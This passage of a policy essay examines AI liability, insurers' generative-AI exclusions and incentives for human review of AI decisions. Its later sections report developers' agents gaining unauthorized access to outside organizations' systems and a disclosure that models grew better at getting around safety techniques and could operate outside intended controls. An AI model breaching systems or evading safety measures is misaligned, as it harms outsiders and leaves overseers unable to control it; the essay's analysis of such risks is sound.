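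Shavell works out when a legal requirement to insure makes people more careful. Someone with $100,000 in assets and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million in harm stands to lose $1,000 on average. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, much closer to the $10,000 of expected harm. Reducing the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point would save the uninsured person $100, but it would cut the premium by $500 if the insurer noticed.

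If the insurer cannot observe care, compulsory insurance tends to make people less careful, even those who would lose everything in an accident whether or not they were insured. In one of Shavell's examples, an injurer with $50 could do $100 of harm, and care that costs $2.49 lowers the chance of an accident from 15 to 10 percent. Without insurance, care saves the injurer $2.50 on average, so the injurer takes it. If the law requires enough insurance for the injurer to be able to pay the full $100, the premium is about $8.80, which leaves the injurer only $41.20 to lose. Care then saves about $2.06, so the injurer stops taking it.

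The alternative is to require a minimum amount of assets from anyone who takes part in a risky activity. This keeps out those with the least to lose and doesn't weaken anyone else's incentive to take care, but it also excludes some people whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks. Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe how much care people take. If insurers can't, either may be better.

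Insurers also have a stake only in what their clients may have to pay. If the law limits damages, as it does for employer health plans, or if few victims claim, as with Robodebt, the insurer pays little and gains little by demanding human review. Compulsory insurance can cover damages that a deployer lacks the assets to pay, but it doesn't correct for legal limits on damages or for victims who don't claim.

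### When insurers prevent more harm than they encourage

Trout turns this trade-off into a general framework. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents, though he notes that the company did not fund the research. He argues that insurance reduces harm on balance when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard. In his framework, insurance can reduce harm most when companies would otherwise be too careless because they could not pay for an accident, are racing competitors or have overconfident managers. How much insurers achieve in practice depends on the client, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the market.

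Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, and least with small risks and harm to a company's own customers, who already give the company some reason to be careful. This fits the table, where insurance increases the value of review only for the deployer that could not have paid.

He lists several tools that insurers use against moral hazard, and two are easy to test on the example. One is a deductible, the part of each loss that the client pays. If the deployer had to pay the first $2.5 million of each error, review would be worth $2 to it even at a flat premium.

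An insurer can also refuse claims from clients that break the policy's terms. Suppose the policy is void unless a person reviews every decision, and secretly dropping review saves $2 per decision. A deployer that can pay $10 million would risk an average of $10 per decision by dropping review, so it keeps reviewing. A deployer with $1 million would risk only $1, so it drops review, and the policy pays nothing to the victims of an error. The insurer therefore has to check, before anything goes wrong, that a client with few assets is reviewing its decisions.

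### The new exclusions

In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording for much of American business insurance, published forms that exclude generative AI. They took effect in January 2026, and insurers can choose whether to add them to a policy. As ISO's parent company, Verisk, described them to Insurance Journal, the three main versions remove different parts of liability cover.

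| Form | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some kinds of copyright infringement. Cover for completed work pays for harm that appears after a contractor has finished a job.

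The exclusion forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can "create content or responses" (*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents). That definition covers both a chatbot that drafts a letter and an agent that moves money. For the exclusion to apply, the harm only has to arise out of the AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. The exclusion could apply to a later claim about that project.

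Some insurers, including W.R. Berkley, have written wider exclusions. Berkley's is for policies that cover directors' decisions, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefits, and it excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. Insurance Journal notes that it also applies to a company's AI policies and procedures, so it would probably exclude a claim that the company had failed to have a person check the output. An insurer that excludes all these claims has no financial reason to ask about human review.

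AIG and Great American also sought permission to exclude AI-related risks, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned in October 2026 that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

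### How many exclusions regulators have approved

American insurers generally have to file new wording with each state. Published figures on how regulators have responded range from about 40 to more than 80 percent, but they measure different things.

Regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI from general liability policies, the highest reported approval rate, according to an April 2026 report by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) gives figures for the wider market from Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurance filings. From January 1 to April 21, 2026, regulators had approved over 41 percent of AI exclusions and rejected less than 1 percent. Most of the rest were presumably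 still awaiting a decision. When regulators objected, it was often because the wording was too broad or did not define generative AI.

A third count, by the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, covers filings up to July 31, 2026. Rosanes reports that it found 4,078 records of AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, and that 2,369 of them (58 percent) were in force. The 58 percent is not an approval rate. Each record is a filing in one state, which could apply to many policies or none.

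All three sources suggest that regulators seldom stop an exclusion, but none shows how many businesses have lost cover. Insurers often file a form so that they can use it later if they choose. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. A Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

Insuraviews also found that about 40 percent of the AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a company's main policy has reached its limit. If insurers add exclusions to these policies first, a company could keep cover for its ordinary AI errors and lose it for the largest ones.

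### Why insurers are withdrawing

In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), the think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies) explains in detail why insurers exclude AI. The paper draws on an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, which tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. AI failed three outright, including the requirements that the maximum possible loss be limited and that the insurer know roughly as much as its client.

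The maximum loss is a problem because many companies use the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If a single defect in a shared model causes all the losses, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average annual payout is the same, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss. Adding more clients who use the same model makes that loss larger.

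This gives an insurer a reason to value human review that no single client has. If a reviewer at each company independently caught 80 percent of the errors, the $10 billion loss would fall to $2 billion. A second AI system built on the same model might repeat the mistake and offer much less protection. But reviewers are not fully independent, since a persuasive error could fool many of them.

Insurers also know little about how their clients use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and reported that underwriters collect little data on clients' AI use. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a separate survey said they had mature controls for autonomous agents (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, *Underwriting the Agent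 Economy*, 2026). The two surveys asked different groups different questions, so the gap is only suggestive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. No insurer had priced that exposure, so the cover worked much like the flat premium in the example.

Past AI losses are a poor guide to future ones. CSIS cites cases of false AI-generated content ranging from a C$812 award against Air Canada over its chatbot's advice to the theft of $25 million from the engineering firm Arup by criminals using deepfakes of its executives. Insurers can't calculate a reliable average from cases like these, and the technology changes before they can collect better data.

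### Specialist policies and vendors' contracts

A small market is growing to replace the lost cover. PYMNTS reports limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. According to CSIS, Armilla, which is backed by insurers at Lloyd's, offers up to $25 million, and AIUC up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest corporate users will need 10 to 100 times these limits. Some small businesses may have no suitable policy to buy. Trades Coverage found no standalone AI policy for contractors among insurers that file their forms with state regulators.

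A specialist policy may also exclude the failure a deployer can do least about. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses from defects in the underlying AI model, because those losses could hit every client at once. They admit that, unless the deployer has kept good records, it is often impossible to tell whether a bad answer came from the model or from how the deployer set it up.

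Deployers cannot expect much from the model's supplier either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Other leading developers, which have trouble insuring themselves, have comparable terms, according to CSIS. A deployer that spends $200,000 a year on a model and loses $10 million because of it could recover at most $200,000. The main exception is that several developers compensate customers who are sued over intellectual property.

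These contracts leave the cost of errors with the deployer, which decides whether to keep human reviewers. This strengthens its incentive to keep them, provided it can pay for the errors. But the developer, which is better placed to reduce the error rate, has less to lose from them. Small deployers are also the least able to negotiate better terms or absorb a large loss.

### Whether insurers reward human review

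No insurer appears to have announced a requirement or a discount for human review of AI decisions, though underwriters may ask about it privately. Some insurers have publicly described fairly similar practices. According to CSIS, Beazley asks structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. Munich Re agrees on an error rate with the client and pays if the system exceeds it. This requires measuring the system's performance, but not human review.

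AIUC makes the most specific demands. It insures only systems that have passed its own standard, AIUC-1, which requires quarterly tests by an outside party. To deal with false answers, for example, the standard calls for software that checks whether an answer has support and for citations that users can follow. These safeguards may do more good than a tired reviewer, and they show that an insurer concerned about losses will not necessarily choose human review.

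Big “I” reports that Testudo, which covers companies that use other firms' generative AI, promised not to subject its clients to "invasive, time-consuming audits." Without audits or some other way to observe its clients, Testudo would have trouble rewarding those that review AI output carefully. Insurers that sell cheap policies have a similar problem, because an insurer that receives $500 a year from a client cannot spend much on finding out whether the client's reviewers read what they approve.

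Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a way for insurers to observe clients cheaply. The insurer would read the log of an agent's actions and estimate the possible loss from how reversible each action is and what the client has at stake. In a simulation, they compared this with charging all users of a product the same price. Under the flat price, low-risk clients overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial companies received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000.

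More accurate premiums changed who paid for losses but did not reduce them. Losses fell only when the same information also triggered review or another safeguard before a risky action. On 1,000 real logs from coding agents, triggering safeguards this way cut the average of the worst 5 percent of losses by 72 percent. Those losses were estimated from the study's own rules about what each action might cost, not from insurance claims, so the result shows what such a system could do if those rules are roughly right.

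Xu and colleagues regard routine sign-off as a hindrance to automation and want a person to step in only when the expected saving in claims exceeds the cost of doing so. This is the deployer's decision rule with the insurer's payout in place of L, so a low policy limit reduces the value of review to the insurer, just as a cap on damages reduces it for the deployer. Limits on specialist policies therefore matter to outsiders as well as to the companies that buy them.

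### What happens to deployers that lose cover

In the simple example, an exclusion moves a deployer from full cover at a flat premium to no insurance. For a company with $10 million or more, the value of review rises from nothing to $8 per decision, so ending silent cover should make the stakes argument more accurate for a large bank or retailer. For a company with $1 million, the value rises only to $0.80, which is still less than the $2 that review costs. The smaller company skips review with or without the exclusion, but the victims of an error now share at most $1 million instead of $10 million.

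The effect on large companies is probably smaller than this, because they were never quite as indifferent to errors as the table suggests. Ordinary policies have limits and deductibles, and a company that makes a terrible mistake may lose customers whether or not it is insured.

A company also has to know that it has lost cover before it can respond. Fenwick, a law firm, warns that insurers may reduce AI cover through definitions and narrower interpretations, without adding an obvious exclusion, and that clients may discover this only when they claim. Large construction companies employ risk managers who watch for such changes, while smaller contractors depend on their brokers. The companies least able to pay for an error may therefore be the last to learn that they are not insured against it.

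Some companies might stop using AI instead, as some small Texas oil operators stopped drilling. CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. AIUC estimates that poor insurance could cost the American economy about $200 billion over ten years by slowing AI adoption, but the estimate is rough and AIUC sells AI insurance. Because many ordinary business tools already include AI, many small companies may keep using it without cover.

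An exclusion could also encourage superficial review. To avoid the exclusion, a company might argue that its employee's decision, not the AI's advice, caused the harm, and offer the employee's signature as proof. The words "arising out of" make this argument difficult, and courts have not settled how broadly the phrase applies. If the argument succeeded, companies would have an incentive to get an employee's signature even if the employee had not checked the AI's advice. The exclusions took effect so recently that there seems to be no study of how deployers have responded.

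### The record of insurers as regulators

Supporters of insurers as private regulators can point to past successes. Property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its mark became an informal condition of getting insurance. Trout and colleagues also credit insurers with helping to halve the workplace injury rate in the United States between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers insure their workers. In both cases, inspectors could directly examine the source of the risk, such as wiring or a machine.

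The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more skeptical. In their 2022 article, *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, they accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm but give many examples of failure. As Trout summarizes the skeptics' case, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, failed to cooperate with one another, and encouraged clients to hide information or take safety measures only for show to avoid liability.

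Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring AI. Insurers first found that they were unintentionally covering losses from hacking, then excluded those losses, and then sold separate policies for them. According to CSIS, a 2025 study by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that those policies largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped to finance the criminals.

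Competition can explain much of this. An insurer that inspects its clients has to charge for the inspections, and a client that dislikes them can go elsewhere. If the insurer learns which safeguards work, its competitors can use the findings without paying for the inspections. Testudo's promise to avoid audits suggests that competition may also discourage inspections in the AI market, although AIUC's requirements show that some clients will accept testing, perhaps because a certificate also helps them win customers.

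CSIS accepts the criticism of cyber insurance but blames the lack of shared incident data, common standards and ways to verify what clients do. It wants governments to help provide these for AI, and points out that even Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardized incident data. Other experts see less need for government help. Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about whether AI could be insured were exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies were already paying some claims and a separate market would develop.

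One CSIS proposal is for states to license independent organizations to check AI systems against a set of standards. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, also sponsored CSIS's research. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows a trial with up to five such organizations from July 2027. Companies can choose whether to take part, and passing a check will count as evidence in their favor if someone sues them. These organizations could give insurers the information they lack, especially if the checks measure how well reviewers catch errors.

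A bill in Ohio, still in committee in August 2026, would presume that a company was not liable for harm within a category that an outside organization had checked. Victims could overcome the presumption only with strong evidence of intentional misconduct, or that the company hid or misrepresented risks. A company with that protection would have much less reason to pay for any safeguard that the organization's standard left out, including human review.

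## Frontier AI developers: possible losses larger than the company

The companies that build the most capable AI models also use them heavily. When Anthropic lets its model Claude write its software, or OpenAI sets hundreds of agents to work on an evaluation, the developer is also a deployer and decides whether a person checks what the agents do. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill whose text the Judiciary Committee has published, likewise defines a deployer as anyone, "including a developer," who operates an AI system for their own use.

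Developers' contracts limit how much customers can recover, but they do not bind third parties. If somebody else's agent enters the systems of a company that never accepted the developer's terms, that company can sue the developer for its whole loss, provided it can show that the developer is legally responsible. What a developer pays third parties is therefore limited mostly by its assets and insurance.

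### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the filing required before it can sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. Anthropic also disclosed that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that insurers may lack the expertise as well as the money.

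These warnings are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Companies list remote dangers in such documents partly so that investors cannot later claim they were not warned. But the filing does describe Anthropic's position as a deployer. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. As Nolan reports, Anthropic told investors that misaligned behavior in this internal work could introduce vulnerabilities or leave models operating outside its intended controls. It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline. In the decision rule, the catch rate d could fall while the possible harm H rises.

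Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes Anthropic for writing so much about the risks to investors and so little about the risks to everyone else. He wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. A share prospectus is mainly about L, the loss that falls on the company. Investors have no financial reason to ask about H unless the company will have to pay for some of it.

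Anthropic has an unusual legal duty to consider outsiders. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the company's stated public purpose, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. But under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty, so an outsider harmed by an Anthropic agent could not.

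### Where the judgment-proof objection fails

Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that, excluding banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash at the end of June 2026. The $131 billion is several hundred times the settlement fund for Lac-Mégantic, and about eight times what the insurers and owners of every large American reactor would pay in total after an accident at one of them.

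Insurance would cover very little of such losses. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower, but all agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible claims (Dey, 2025). Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) mentions copyright suits that could cost OpenAI billions of dollars, and a suit by the family of a teenager who died by suicide. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said that insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" (Stocktwits' *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*).

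Anthropic has already had to pay $1.5 billion, more than OpenAI's reported cover, to settle a copyright case brought by authors. Its insurance did not pay for all of it, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The settlement is only a little over 1 percent of the company's cash.

A company like Anthropic can pay for accidents of that size, and for ones ten or twenty times larger, so it is not judgment-proof against them. Because it has so little insurance, it would pay mostly with its own money. A wealthy company with no insurance also has no moral hazard. If victims file claims and the courts hold it responsible, the stakes argument works for it about as well as it could for anyone.

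Not all of the cash would be available to compensate victims, though. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Williams notes that the company needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending. After a terrible accident, many customers would leave, and suppliers would be claiming money at the same time as the victims. The company could, however, sell more shares while investors still believed in it. Roughly $100 billion is a fair guess at what such a company could pay, but it is far too high for a start-up that adapts a free model and deploys its own agents.

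### How much of the worst losses a rich company bears

An ability to pay $100 billion would cover nearly every accident, but it might leave out a good part of the harm. Losses from disasters often follow a pattern in which a few events account for much of the total. The Pareto distribution is a standard way to describe this. Suppose that a serious accident does at least $1 billion of harm, and that the chance of its exceeding x billion dollars is

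P(harm > x) = (1/x)^a

The exponent a sets how quickly large accidents become rare, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. If a is greater than 1, the average harm in billions of dollars is a/(a − 1). A company that can pay at most K billion bears an average of

1 + (1 − K^(1 − a))/(a − 1)

The table applies these formulas to a company with $100 billion.

| Exponent | Average harm | Accidents that exceed $100 billion | Average the company bears | Company's share of the harm |
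|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 billion | 0.01% | $1.99 billion | 99.5% |
| 1.5 | $3 billion | 0.1% | $2.8 billion | 93% |
| 1.2 | $6 billion | 0.4% | $4.0 billion | 67% |
| 1.05 | $21 billion | 0.8% | $5.1 billion | 24% |

With an exponent of 1.2, only one accident in 250 is too large for the company to pay for in full. But those accidents do $600 billion of harm on average, and the company pays $100 billion of it. Averaged over all accidents, the remaining $500 billion comes to $2 billion per accident, a third of all the harm.

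A company that bears two thirds of the harm still has a strong reason to keep human review. It drops review when the error rate falls to 1.5 times the rate at which society would want it dropped, compared with ten times in the two-dollar review example. If the error rate halved every year, the company would go without worthwhile review for about seven months, compared with more than three years in that example. With an exponent of 1.05, the period would be about two years.

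This assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors whatever their size. Some safeguards, such as a person who can shut down every agent at once, matter only for the worst accidents. A safeguard that prevents only accidents above $100 billion is worth six times as much to society as to the company if the exponent is 1.2. A rich developer may therefore be careful about the failures it expects and still spend too little on preventing the ones that could destroy it.

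More money does little to change this. With an exponent of 1.2, doubling the company's means to $200 billion raises the share of the harm it bears from 67 to 71 percent. It would need about $40 trillion to bear 90 percent.

Nobody knows the right exponent for AI accidents, or whether they follow a Pareto distribution at all. The result for an exponent of 1.05 also depends heavily on accidents so large that it hardly makes sense to measure them in dollars. More than half of the $21 billion average comes from the part of each accident's harm above $100 trillion, which is roughly the world's annual output. If an accident can cost no more than that, the average falls to about $9.8 billion and the company bears about half of it. The same ceiling makes little difference with an exponent of 1.2, raising the company's share to 73 percent.

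### Harms after which no court could award damages

The calculation so far assumes that a court can order payment. After the worst accidents Anthropic lists, the court, the company or the people who could sue it might no longer exist. Anthropic's filing refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," and Nolan reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

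Suppose one serious accident in 10,000 is of this kind, society values its harm at $100 trillion, and the rest are ordinary accidents with an exponent of 1.2. The rare accidents raise the average harm by $10 billion, to $16 billion, but add almost nothing to what the company expects to pay. The company's share of the average harm drops from two thirds to a quarter. If it had a trillion dollars instead of $100 billion, its share would still be only 30 percent.

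Managers would be among the victims of such an accident, so they have a reason to be careful even without the threat of legal liability. But a manager's own life is a tiny part of the harm, and the manager also stands to gain from success. People who think the danger is considerable are building these systems anyway. Many of them would argue that everyone is safer with a careful developer at the front of the field than with a careless one. That may be true, but it depends on a judgment about competitors, and liability provides no check on whether that judgment is correct.

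Whatever makes a developer pay for this part of the harm has to do so beforehand, or in a smaller case that it survives.

### Who paid for the 2026 incidents

The developers' agents have already harmed outsiders. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, affected a German wiki, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and entered a nonpublic Medicare portal run by the Australian government. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and Google disclosed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May.

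No developer appears to have announced compensating these outsiders, though there may have been private settlements. If there were none, the organizations paid for their own investigations and repairs, and the users whose images leaked got nothing. These costs were presumably small relative to the developers' resources, so inability to pay cannot explain any failure to compensate them.

Victims also cannot seek payment for harm they don't know about. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). As with Robodebt, the expected payment is q·H, and q is zero if the victim never discovers the breach.

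Some of the cost may fall on companies that had nothing to do with the incidents. In *When AI goes off-script* (2026), the law firm Browne Jacobson expects the OpenAI incident to make insurers rethink cyber risk and restrict cover or sharply raise premiums for some businesses. A business that pays more for insurance because other companies' agents might attack it bears an externalized cost even if it is never attacked.

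Oversight of AI developers has changed more visibly than how much they pay for errors. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access like that of its own employees. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with four outside groups. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can ask for delays.

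These evaluators could find out whether a developer's own reviewers are paying attention, which insurers and courts have trouble observing. Their work differs from human review because they do not approve agents' actions. Their findings are not yet linked to what the developer pays.

### Weil's punitive damages

Ordinary damages would be small in cases like these because the agents did limited harm. The incidents matter mainly because a similar failure could have been much worse. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts charge developers for this risk through punitive damages when it is uninsurable, even if nobody at the company acted maliciously or recklessly. He would also apply strict liability to the most dangerous AI development and require insurance for the part of the risk that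 insurers can cover.

Suppose that one kind of agent failure usually does $10 million of harm, but one in 10,000 causes a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm and leaves nobody able to collect damages. Each ordinary failure then carries $1 billion of uncompensated risk. A court that followed Weil would award the victim $10 million and add about $1 billion for that risk. If one decision in a million contains such an error and a reviewer catches 80 percent of them, the value of reviewing a decision rises from $8 to $808.

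Weil's proposal covers harms that no later lawsuit could, and an award of this size would hurt the largest developers without bankrupting them. The proposal would also give developers two reasons to use human review. Review prevents some of the incidents that lead to awards. A developer might also argue for a smaller award on the grounds that its reviewers would have stopped the failure from growing, which reduced the uninsurable risk.

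The main difficulty is estimating the 10,000. The right award is $10 billion if the true figure is 1,000, and $100 million if it is 100,000. Experts disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe by far more than a factor of 100, and a jury would have to choose a figure. Also, not every small incident will resemble the large one that people fear. If the worst accidents have different causes, developers would pay heavily for errors that provide little evidence about them.

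American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will be acceptable, and the award in the example is 100 times the compensation. Weil's approach might survive because the Court has considered harm that could have resulted, but no court has counted the end of civilization as such a harm. Developers would also have a strong reason to keep small incidents quiet, since admitting to a $10 million mistake could cost them $1 billion.

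Courts could adopt parts of the proposal without waiting for a legislature. So far it remains an academic one.

### Trout's insurance mandate

Insurers can charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Trout's framework for regulation by insurance recommends a specialized insurer for leading developers. Under his proposal, the government would require insurance only for catastrophic AI risks, and developers would remain responsible for routine claims. They could not meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurance company that insures only its owner. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive. A captive can set aside money for claims, but the money at risk is still the developer's own, so no outsider gains a reason to inspect the developer.

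A mandate can reasonably leave out routine claims for rich companies, which can already pay for them. For catastrophes, the mandate's benefit depends on the size of the company. The table uses the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2 and assumes that a mandate adds $20 billion of cover above the developer's own money.

| Developer's own money | Share of the harm it bears without insurance | Share that it and its insurer bear with $20 billion of cover |
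|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 17% | 55% |
| $10 billion | 47% | 58% |
| $100 billion | 67% | 68% |

The mandate would change a great deal for a small developer if the premium reflected how careful the company was, but it adds almost nothing to the money a company like Anthropic has at stake. The largest companies would still gain an inspector, the insurer, with its own money to lose. That could be valuable if the insurer learned to tell good control of agents from bad.

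Probably no one would sell $20 billion of cover. Private insurers offer each American nuclear site $500 million, and they know much more about reactors than about AI. A $500 million policy would raise the small developer's share from 17 to 23 percent. A mutual insurer owned by the developers could pool more, but it would have few members, and they compete fiercely. A defect copied from company to company could also cause losses at several members at once.

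In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout separately proposes that the government cover risks no private insurer will take and charge each developer a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk it creates. Because the developer pays before any accident, the scheme works even for accidents that no court could deal with. The fee would reward human review only if the experts looked closely at each company's controls and changed their estimates accordingly. If they gave every developer much the same estimate, the fee would be a tax on operating. No government has adopted either of Trout's schemes.

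### The turn to liability in Washington

The Trump administration has resisted new AI safety rules and says that existing liability law can serve instead. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who used to direct AI policy at the White House, both argue that liability law would be more effective than new regulation. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm." It did not specify the consequences for developers that fail to comply.

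Making developers pay for the harm their agents cause is attractive because officials do not have to decide how developers should supervise those agents. Developers know their systems better than officials do and can look for the cheapest way to prevent harm. A company that finds human review useless could spend the money on something better.

But existing law may not be strong enough. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents establish who pays when an agent does harm or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it is unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. When a customer runs the agent, people also dispute whether the customer or the developer should pay. That dispute doesn't arise when developers run their own agents, so the 2026 incidents would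 have been relatively simple test cases.

Under negligence law, human review helps protect a developer from liability only if courts come to regard it as reasonable care. Until they do, developers know that they might be sued but not what would protect them, so some will hire more reviewers and others will hire more lawyers.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The bill is well suited to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim had no contract with the developer. Easier suits would raise q, the share of the harm that victims recover, and so increase the value of any safeguard that works, including review. They would not address accidents that cause losses larger than the company can pay.

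Several senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face criminal as well as civil liability when the models are misused. They argue that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). If criminal liability reached individual executives, it would not depend on the company's assets, and it would affect the manager who decides to skip a review more directly than a loss to shareholders does. But executives who fear prosecution might also require signatures for everything, even if the people signing had not read the material.

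Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Dick Durbin sponsor the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. Hawley compares them to a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the maker (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). According to the bill's findings, product liability can encourage safety while giving developers and deployers certainty.

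The bill could weaken human review among customers who deploy a developer's model. These customers could be liable for misusing the system or modifying it without permission, but they could ask a court to dismiss them from the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Suppose a bank uses an agent from a very rich developer and lays off the people who checked its decisions. If an error then harms a stranger, the bank may be able to leave the case because the developer can pay the damages. The developer's best defense would be to require human review in its instructions, so that a bank without reviewers would be misusing the product. Whether the bill preserved review would then depend on how developers wrote their instructions and whether courts enforced them.

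Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would instead give both developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)). A bank that deployed an AI system would owe this duty even if its supplier was rich. This design is more promising for human review, provided that courts examine what the reviewers did.

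| Measure | Who could be liable | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trump administration's use of existing law | Developers, possibly their customers | Policy statements in autumn 2026, with no new statute |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Draft released in October 2026 |
| Senators' call for civil and criminal liability | Makers and users of advanced models | Bipartisan push in the Senate |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Introduced in September 2025 |
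| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deployers | Discussion draft from March 2026 |

### Immunity, and what developers have asked for

Other proposals would reduce developers' liability on certain conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) reasons that a company can be open about its practices if it need not fear lawsuits, so a law could offer immunity to developers that accept outside audits and publish more about their systems. DuPont's refusal to study its own chemical shows why this is worth considering. But immunity has the same drawback as the Ohio bill, because developers would have less reason to maintain safeguards that the auditors do not check.

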